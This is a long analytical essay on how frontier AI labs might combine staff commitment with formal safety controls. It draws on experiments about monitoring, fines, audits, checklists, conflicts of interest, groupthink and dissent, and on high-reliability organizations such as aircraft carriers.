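The less-careful-rival argument could be correct for some lab. In the two-lab example, a lab that speeds up alone raises its odds of leading by 20 percentage points. If the safety gap between the labs is ten points, the better odds of leading remove two points of risk and rushing adds one, so overall risk falls by one point. With a five-point gap, the two effects would cancel out. With a smaller gap, speeding up would increase overall risk even if the rival never responded.

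For a lead to be worth the risk, it must also change what happens after the rival catches up. Suppose the other lab finishes its own AI anyway, and it is just as dangerous. The world then faces both risks, which come to 28% if they are independent, and it doesn't matter who was first. If rushing added a percentage point to each risk, the total would rise to about 30%. The leader therefore has to do something useful before the rival catches up, such as developing safety methods that the rival will adopt.

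A lab must therefore use its lead for safety. Suppose the careful lab is safer only because it plans to stop for six months of testing before the last step, but it reaches that point only two months ahead of its rival. If it stops, it gives up the lead, which is the outcome it sped up to avoid. If it continues, its AI is no safer than the rival's and the race has achieved nothing. *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks why labs that say competition won't let them slow down today would find it any easier later. It proposes that one company stop altogether, which would at least be a hard signal to ignore, but concedes that this probably wouldn't solve the coordination problem.

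Anthropic has given up a lead at least once. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is evidence of restraint, but the company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so the decision also depended on competitors' progress.

A plan to pause would be more convincing if the lab made it before gaining a lead. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* asks whether a lab can accelerate now and pause later without an explicit plan for stopping that its employees understand and support. Such a plan would need to name the test result that triggers the pause and the person with authority to end it. A binding plan would be a formal safety control, so the case for racing would depend on the lab having one. An outsider would also have to compare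 the lab's precautions with its rivals', because the staff of every lab may sincerely believe that theirs are the best. The hardest evidence to fake would come from outsiders observing whether the lab slowed down when it reached its trigger with a competitor close behind.

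## Experiments on checking people who already care

If Ouchi was right that obvious monitoring makes people merely comply, checking on lab employees who are worried about AI risk might make them less careful. No experiment has tested this on frontier lab staff, but there is good evidence about students, parents, doctors and factory owners.

### When control backfires

The best-known laboratory test comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), in which students played a game in pairs. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives double that number. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expects selfishness should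 always require one.

The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, with different students playing each version. The agents said how much they would give in either case.

| Minimum | Average gift if the principal leaves the agent free | Average gift if the principal insists on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

When the minimum was 10, a principal who trusted the agent could expect 46 points, while one who insisted on the minimum could expect 35. Insisting earned the principal more only when the minimum was 20. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the principal's decision as a sign of distrust.

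These averages combine selfish agents, who give more when a minimum is imposed, with generous agents, who give less. Suppose that, of ten agents, four would freely give nothing and six would give 40 each, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish four give 10 each. If it also annoys the generous six into giving only 22 each, the average falls to about 17. A lab full of people worried about AI risk has few selfish employees and many generous ones, so this experiment supports the case for leaving such people alone.

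However, the minimum in this example also raises the smallest gift from 0 to 10. The average matters most to an employer who wants a lot of good research, but the least careful person matters more if one careless engineer can leave a model open to thieves. In that case, a control can be worth having even if it makes everyone else a little less generous.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the low and medium versions of the game four times, with a total of 476 subjects. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undermine its effectiveness significantly. In the small model of care, where monitoring reduces an employee's concern, the original result corresponds to losing more than one unit of concern per unit of monitoring. The repetitions suggest that the loss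 is usually closer to one unit, or below it.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their subjects how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. The subjects objected to control about as strongly as those in the original study had, although the same people had reacted more mildly in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 subjects and paid everyone a flat fee, so the points were worth nothing. The hidden costs of control now clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to object to control more strongly when they lose no money by objecting. If a lab's researchers say in a survey that an outside audit would ruin their motivation, the lab should probably expect some loss of motivation, but less than they predict.

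The effect of a control also depends on who imposes it. In one version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the minimum of 10 was a rule of the game, and agents gave considerably more than when their own principal had chosen the same minimum. The negative effect of control can also disappear when two people have an informal agreement and the minimum binds both. A release rule that applies to the chief executive as well as the engineers, and that the lab wrote before anyone was under suspicion, should therefore cause less resentment than a manager who suddenly starts checking one team's work.

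The game leaves out honest mistakes, because an agent who means to give 40 points gives 40 points. It can show how control affects people's goodwill, but not how often well-meaning people make mistakes.

### When a fine becomes a price

A control can also backfire if people learn from it that the penalty for a violation is small. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents did not collect their children by four in the afternoon. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

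These averages come from the paper's figures for each centre:

| Late parents per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was cancelled. Gneezy and Rustichini's most developed explanation is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. Their contract stated the closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have worried that the manager would eventually do something serious, such as expel the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents didn't forget this when it was cancelled.

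In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the same two researchers repeated the experiment for 18 weeks with records for each family. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. This is somewhat reassuring for a lab with committed staff, because they are more like the families who were usually on time.

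The effect seen in Haifa may not be general. In later surveys, people who read about a similar day-care centre said that a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. What people say about an imaginary fine is weaker evidence than how they respond to a real one. But Gneezy and Rustichini also thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped lateness altogether.

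A lab might let a team skip a safety test if the team writes a one-page justification. If nobody ever rejects a justification, writing one works like a $2.70 charge for skipping the test. Engineers who used to feel uneasy about missing a test may now feel that an afternoon of writing makes up for it, and their unease might not return if the lab abolishes the form. A rule that forbids release until the test is complete avoids this problem because a team can't write a justification instead of running the test.

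### Clean hands

Doctors and nurses presumably don't want to infect their patients. They know that dirty hands spread disease, their training stresses it, and cleaning their hands takes less than a minute. *Combating Healthcare-Associated Infections in Modern Hospitals* calls hand hygiene protocols the most important measure for preventing infections that people catch in hospital. If sincere concern were enough to make people careful, hand hygiene would be an easy case.

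*Systematic Review of Studies on Compliance with Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care* (Erasmus et al., 2010) covers 96 studies. Compliance means the number of times staff cleaned their hands divided by the number of times they had occasion to (*Not in their hands only*). The median rate was 40% overall, 32% for doctors and 48% for nurses. It was 21% before contact with a patient and 47% afterwards. Cleaning one's hands before touching a patient mostly protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards also protects oneself. Staff were therefore less reliable when the benefit went mostly to somebody else, though people may also just notice dirty hands more after using them.

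Adherence to hand hygiene guidelines varies a great deal between hospitals. According to *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room*, studies from 1981 to 2000 found average rates between 5% and 81%. In the emergency surgical room it describes, the rate was 41.3%. The researchers thought that long hours and tiredness reduced adherence, and that staff might miss the procedure during a life-threatening emergency. They also thought that staff were more alert in the mornings, when senior doctors were generally around.

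*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) gives a more precise measurement of the Hawthorne effect, which is people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. A Canadian hospital had fitted its soap and gel dispensers with electronic counters that worked whether or not an auditor was present, so the researchers could compare dispensers that an auditor could see with dispensers that no auditor could see. On average, staff used those in an auditor's view 3.75 times an hour each, and the others 1.48 times. The rate rose after the auditors arrived, so the difference wasn't just due to auditors choosing to stand in busy corridors.

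The people in the corridor presumably cared about their patients just as much when nobody was watching as when the auditor was there. The auditor either reminded them to act on that concern or made them embarrassed not to. If resentment of monitoring reduced their effort, it was far too weak to cancel this effect while the auditor was present. A comparison like this can't rule out that resentment made them less careful after the auditor left, or over the following months.

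The same figures are a reason for caution about audits. A hospital that relied on its auditors' counts would have thought its staff were much more careful than they usually were. An outsider who visits a lab for a week may be misled in the same way. This is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are around often enough that people stop behaving differently in front of them.

Safety work at a lab differs from hand washing in some ways that favour relying on belief. A nurse may need to clean her hands dozens of times in a shift and can easily miss some, whereas a lab releases a major model only a few times a year, and everybody knows that the decision matters. The small tasks those decisions depend on, such as reading the hundredth transcript of a model's behaviour or removing a former colleague's access to the model's files, are more like hand washing. People do them when they are tired,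 and skipping one once usually has no visible result.

### Inspectors and the people who pay them

California's workplace safety regulator chose companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which made it possible to measure the effect of inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable effect on employment, sales or the companies' survival.

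It seems more likely that the inspectors found real dangers the companies had failed to fix than that the companies discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The cost of injuries fell more than their number, and expensive injuries are usually the hardest to hide. The study didn't measure how much managers cared about their workers. Some surely cared a lot, and it would be useful to know whether inspections helped less at companies whose managers did.

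Factory inspectors know roughly what to look for, such as a missing guard on a saw, so the result applies best to precautions a lab can list in advance, such as limits on who can copy a model's files. It provides little evidence about whether an inspector could discover a new kind of danger before the lab's own researchers do.

An inspection can also be worthless if the inspector depends on the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution.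 Independent teams sent by the researchers found that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment involving 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

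Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from no longer having plants pay the auditors and how much came from repeating the measurements.

The old audit system in Gujarat would have counted as a formal safety control, since it had outside auditors, written reports and legal limits, yet it let most of the polluters through. A lab that chooses its own evaluators, pays them and can decline to invite them back should expect some of the same pressure on their reports, even if everyone involved has better intentions than the Gujarat auditors had. An evaluator who shares the staff's fear of AI may be harder to corrupt, but she may also think the lab is the most responsible one in the industry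 and hesitate to publish a report that would help its rivals.

### A checklist on paper

Surgeons care whether their patients live, and a mistake during surgery can kill within minutes. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested whether a simple 19-item checklist could still help them, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. Before the anaesthetic, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned operation, and before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the instruments and sponges.

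Researchers followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world before the hospitals introduced the surgical checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the time, or from surgeons knowing that researchers were counting their complications.

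A much larger test later came from Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The hospitals reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results were consistent with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues had seen.

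In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that teams hadn't really used the checklist. A nurse can tick all the boxes in a few seconds while the surgeon is already at work. The eight original hospitals had local researchers who introduced the checklist and helped staff use it, whereas many Ontario hospitals were mainly given a deadline. Another explanation is that Ontario had less room for improvement, since its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the original study's rate after it. That comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different kinds of patients and operations.

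If Leape was right, Ontario's hospitals had staff who cared and a written control, but together they did very little. Lab managers could easily produce the same result. A release form might include a question about whether the team has considered the risk that its model deceives people, and a busy engineer could sincerely answer yes after thirty seconds' thought. The form would work better if it required the test results and the name of someone who had tried to find a fault in them. A lab would also need to check occasionally what the team had actually done, because the forms will show everything as complete either way.

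Ontario performs so many operations that researchers could compare deaths before and after the checklist, and they saw so little difference that they knew something was wrong. A frontier lab can count leaked files or failed tests, but catastrophes are too rare to compare across two three-month periods. A lab could therefore keep a useless control for years, even if committed staff filled in every form.

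### Trust and contracts

Research on business partners bears more directly on whether belief and controls are substitutes or complements. A company that hires another can write a detailed contract or rely on trust and shared expectations about how partners should behave. Many theorists had argued that a contract signals distrust and so hinders a good relationship, much as Falk and Kosfeld later found with their minimum.

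In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers whose companies bought information services, such as running a data centre, from outside suppliers. More detailed contracts tended to go with closer and more cooperative relationships, the opposite of what we would expect if contracts and trust were substitutes. Managers who had both were more satisfied with the results. A good contract can make it safer to trust a partner, because each side has less to lose if the other is dishonest. A good relationship helps when something happens that the contract doesn't cover.

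*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of 33,051 business relationships and found a pattern similar to that in the single-industry survey. Contracts, trust and shared norms tended to occur together, and each was associated with better performance. The strength of the connection depended on the country's institutions, the type and length of the relationship, and how researchers measured the connection.

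This is the most direct evidence for the complement view, but it is mostly correlational. Companies probably put more effort into both the contract and the relationship when a deal is important to them, so the two would occur together even if neither helped the other. A lab that takes catastrophe seriously might likewise hire worried people and pay for strict reviewers. If that lab had a good safety record, an outsider would find it hard to tell which of the two caused it, or whether one alone would have been enough.

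Business partners also write contracts to protect themselves. If a supplier breaks its promises, the customer notices, complains and perhaps sues. Most of the people a lab's controls are meant to protect have no contract with the lab and no such remedy.

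## Experiments on self-interest, group agreement and honest judgement

A lab's employees can say what they think and still be wrong in a way that suits their employer. An engineer who has spent a year building a model may have to decide whether an odd test result is a warning or noise. If she wants her company to do well, she may decide it's noise without noticing that she had a preference. Psychologists have produced this bias in experiments with business students and professional auditors. Appeals to honesty do little to remove it, because people who have it already think they are being honest.

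### Two sides of one accident

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave 98 MBA students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award, and accurate guesses earned them money or marks.

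Both sides therefore had good reason to guess correctly, but the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of pairs ran out of time without a deal. The researchers asked another group of pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In that group, the average gap was $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

In earlier experiments, telling people about this self-serving bias did not change their guesses or their chances of settling. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. It largely disappeared when people read the case before learning which side they would be on.

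Unlike the engineer in the example, who knew which side she was on before the test began, a reviewer from outside the project can read the results without having taken a side. A lab could also require each team to write down the best reasons to think its model is dangerous before anyone decides on a release. Worried staff would probably write a better list than indifferent staff, so belief and the control would complement each other. A training course on bias would probably help much less than either measure.

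This kind of bias could also affect the argument that rivals are less careful. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) found in *Conveniently Upset* that people who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe that partners were corrupt. Similarly, a lab that gains from racing may easily believe that its rivals are reckless. But this is only a possibility, because a later experiment with enough participants to detect an effect of the original size found no such bias.

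### Valuing a company for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can take a side in public and then judge impartially in private. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of an invented company. The agents first wrote reports for their clients, then gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they knew should be as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

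The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Neither group managed to set aside its client's point of view, though both had a reason to. The buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a similar experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

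How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. There were only 56 agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But even those on a flat fee favoured their clients, which suggests that a lab wouldn't make its staff neutral just by taking away their shares.

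Moore and colleagues also gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. When the auditors worked out their own figures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and several worried that its fate reflected badly on them, so they were probably more suspicious than usual.

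Unlike real auditors, nobody in these experiments risked punishment for fraud. The agents may also have been trying to be consistent with their public reports. That might make matters worse at a lab, where an employee who has told her friends for years that her company is the careful one may feel pressure to keep believing it.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term moral seduction for the gradual version of this process, in which professionals don't notice how compromised they have become. An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a false pollution reading may have known it was false, but the agents who valued the invented company apparently believed their own numbers. Threatening to punish liars would therefore not have helped much with the agents. Changing who appoints the reviewer would be more useful.

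### What happens when people admit a conflict

A company could instead disclose its conflicts of interest and let others allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

In one experiment, 147 students played a guessing game with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if their estimator was accurate, and the others earned more if their estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators paired with this second group saw a note in large type disclosing how their adviser was paid.

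| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, estimator not told | Adviser gains from a high guess, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict of interest. Estimators who knew were more sceptical, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know. Most students underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value by accident.

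Cain therefore describes a second experiment, with 261 people, on the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. A direct replication later confirmed that advisers give more biased advice after disclosure.

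In *The Limits of Transparency* (2011), Loewenstein, Cain and Sah give two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, although a smaller group became more restrained for fear that estimators would ignore them. Advisers may also feel that misleading someone they have warned is less wrong. In a follow-up, participants judged biased advice as less unethical when a disclosure came first.

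Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. In another experiment, advisers could win a prize by persuading people to choose the worse of two dice games. Among people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest and 81% when they did. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or take time to think.

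Professionals may ignore warnings about conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers saw the authors' declarations of conflicts and others didn't. This made no difference to their recommendations, according to *Study*, a university news report (Maderer, 2019).

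The evidence most favourable to a lab with a strong mission comes from Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*. She found that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest give less biased advice if they think the norm is to put clients first, and more biased advice if they think it is to look after themselves. A lab whose staff put the public first might therefore become more careful after admitting its commercial interests. However, Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying. They think it remains dangerous when the bias is unintentional. Unintentional bias is the more likely problem among people who sincerely fear a catastrophe.

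Anthropic told investors that its technology might threaten humanity. The warning was useful, but it did not necessarily make the company more cautious. Some employees may even feel that the public, having been warned, now shares responsibility for the risk. No experiment has tested this at an AI company.

Professionals also seem to judge rules differently when the rules apply to them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, physicians were biased towards their own profession when they judged conflict-of-interest rules, and financial planners showed similar or stronger bias. AI companies have written most of their own safety policies, so this kind of bias may matter more than bias in any single test.

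### Does being good give people permission to be bad?

Moral licensing is the tendency to feel entitled to a lapse after doing something good. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to work on safety might feel she has earned the right to skip a tedious check. If the effect were large, it would be a serious problem for labs that rely on staff belief, because their most committed employees would feel the most entitled to lapses.

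In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had 46 students write stories about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then gave them a chance to donate to charity. Those who had used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, and those who had used unflattering words gave $5.30. With about fifteen people in each group, a few generous students could have produced much of this difference.

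Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with more than 7,000 participants, and found a fairly small average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this using two methods, one of which left a little over half of the effect and the other none. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to repeat the results of Sachdeva's team, with 940 people in the largest attempt, and failed each time.

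Other research finds the opposite effect, that people who see a good act as part of who they are go on to behave consistently with it. That may describe many safety researchers better, so moral licensing is a weak argument against relying on staff belief. The finding that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure is more reliable, and it would hold even if the broader theory were wrong.

### Groupthink

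The psychologist Irving Janis thought that groups could make individuals' bias worse. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close group care more about agreeing than about testing their assumptions. His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which President Kennedy and his advisers sent about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, had written memos against the plan but said little in the decisive meetings. The president's brother had privately told him to stop pressing his objections.

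Janis found similar behaviour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, in the decision to advance into North Korea in 1950, and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. He later added the Watergate cover-up, and other writers have applied his theory to the Challenger launch. One of his warning signs was a group's unquestioned belief in its own morality, which leads members to overlook the ethical consequences of their actions. A company with a mission to protect humanity should probably watch for this sign.

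Janis also listed conditions that make groupthink more likely. A lab that selects staff for commitment to a mission meets some of them.

| Condition | Does a mission-selected lab meet it? |
|---|---|
| Members are close and want to belong | Probably while it is small, less clearly with 5,000 employees |
| Members have similar backgrounds and beliefs | Often, since most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community |
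| The group is cut off from outside opinion | Partly, because staff keep secrets but also publish research and know people at other labs |
| The leader promotes a preferred answer | It depends on the leader and the decision |
| The group has no methodical way of deciding | No, if it has a written release policy and follows it |
| An outside threat causes stress, and no alternative looks better than the leader's | Often, when a rival is about to release a stronger model |

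Anthropic also has a habit of open internal debate, which is evidence against groupthink because Janis expected members to censor themselves. But the evidence is weaker if people debate only how to carry out a decision and not the decision itself. Kennedy's advisers, for example, could have argued for days about which beach to use for the Bay of Pigs landing without questioning whether to invade.

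Esser's (1998) review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found only weak and mixed laboratory support for Janis's theory of groupthink. Closeness within a group, which Janis considered essential, mostly did not make decisions worse. Leaders who pushed their own solution did more consistent harm. In an early experiment by Flowers (1977), student teams with open-minded leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, while the team's closeness made no significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) found that in historical cases, faulty procedures predicted groupthink better than closeness or outside threats did.

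Later research has also weakened the historical examples. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records that hadn't been available to Janis. He thought Kennedy's political calculations, such as his fear of looking weak, explained the decision better than a wish for harmony among his advisers.

There is little evidence that hiring people who like each other and share a purpose will, by itself, make a lab's decisions worse. But the same research suggests that procedures matter more than closeness, so a lab shouldn't give up its procedures because its staff are close. Of the six conditions in the table, a written release policy most clearly helps the lab avoid bad decisions.

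Janis's remedies were mostly procedures too:

- The leader should hold back his own opinion at the start.
- Separate groups should work on the same question under different leaders.
- Outside experts should attend meetings and challenge the members.
- At least one member should argue against the majority at each meeting.
- After reaching a preliminary decision, the group should meet again to air any remaining doubts.

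Kennedy used several methods like these during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely, and his advisers split into smaller groups to develop competing plans. Many of them had also advised him on the Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis thought they did much better the second time because they worked differently, but they had also spent eighteen months reflecting on that humiliating failure.

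### Real and assigned dissent

The easiest remedy for companies to copy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group regardless of their own opinion. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared this with sincere disagreement and found that a person who really held the minority view stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

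In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested the same idea on 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three in which either all members initially preferred the same option or one preferred a different one. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. The groups then chose further information to read, and tended to pick what supported their preference. Sincere disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

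Dissenters can be useful even when they are wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which no member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members at first favoured different candidates found the best one more often than groups that agreed from the start, even if nobody had favoured that candidate at first.

These results show one benefit of staff belief, because a formal rule that somebody must object works better when the objector means it. They are less encouraging about selecting staff for a shared mission. Employees at such a lab may argue fiercely about test thresholds and release dates, but hardly any think the lab should stop building frontier models, because people who think so mostly don't apply. To hear that objection, the lab can appoint a devil's advocate, which works less well than sincere dissent,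 or give real access and influence to outsiders who disagree.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Shared assumptions matter most when a company counts on several people to catch each other's mistakes. Imagine three conscientious reviewers who each miss 10% of the faults in a model. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

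or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 faults, one gets through.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share. Perhaps all three learned from the same few papers that a certain kind of deception doesn't occur in models like this one. Each reviewer still misses 10% of faults, so each looks as good as before. But 5% of the faults are now invisible to all three. They each miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults independently, so the share that gets past everyone is

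0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. Fifty faults get through instead of one.

Hiring a fourth reviewer with the same training would make almost no difference, because she would miss the same fifty faults. Making the three reviewers more worried about catastrophe might reduce their other misses, but these account for hardly any of the faults that get through. The lab would do much better to replace one of them with an outsider who doesn't share the blind spot. If she also misses 10% of faults, but her misses are unrelated to theirs, only about 0.5% get past all three. Even if she were careless and missed 30%, the figure would be about 1.6%, less than a third of the figure with three careful insiders.

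Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is at a real lab. A company could roughly estimate it by planting faults in a model and checking whether its reviewers miss the same ones, although it could only plant faults that somebody had already thought of. The calculation also assumes that the outsider thinks differently from the staff, but many independent evaluators come from the same AI safety community as the labs' staff and may have learned from the same papers.

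## Naval Reactors and other high-reliability organizations

Most experiments on care and judgement last an afternoon, and the longest run for a few months. A lab that relied on its staff's beliefs would need people to stay careful for many years, including years when nothing went wrong. Some organizations have managed this. Known as high-reliability organizations, they run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, and researchers who study them often give their culture much of the credit.

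### Culture on the flight deck

Karl Weick, in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), made the best-known case for culture, with examples from air traffic control and NASA. When a technology is too complex for any manager to foresee everything that might go wrong, an organization needs people who can recognize a surprise and deal with it themselves. Like Ouchi, Weick thought that people who share a culture can make such decisions without asking headquarters, because their choices tend to be compatible. A rulebook can also make decisions consistent, but it leaves less room to improvise.

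*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which the Berkeley researchers studied alongside air traffic control and an electricity grid. The carriers had a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights immediately if he saw a danger, without asking anyone. His superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right.

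The crew also checked each other constantly. A landing aircraft catches a cable with its hook, and sailors must set each of the four engines that control the cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as they made these settings. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

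This record is impressive because the crew kept changing. Almost everyone on a carrier leaves within about forty months, and many of the replacements have never seen an aircraft close up. Rochlin and colleagues credited long-serving petty officers, officers who had worked on other carriers, and continuous training. A carrier replaces roughly a quarter of its crew in ten months, while Anthropic's recent growth has left it with about one newcomer for every person who could teach one. Anthropic also has no group of similar organizations from which to borrow experienced people, as a carrier does.

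Carriers are good evidence that a safety culture can survive turnover, but the Navy does not rely on enthusiasm to maintain it. A ship coming out of a refit spends weeks practising with a few aircraft before it handles many. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, researchers saw that the risks to the crew had increased.

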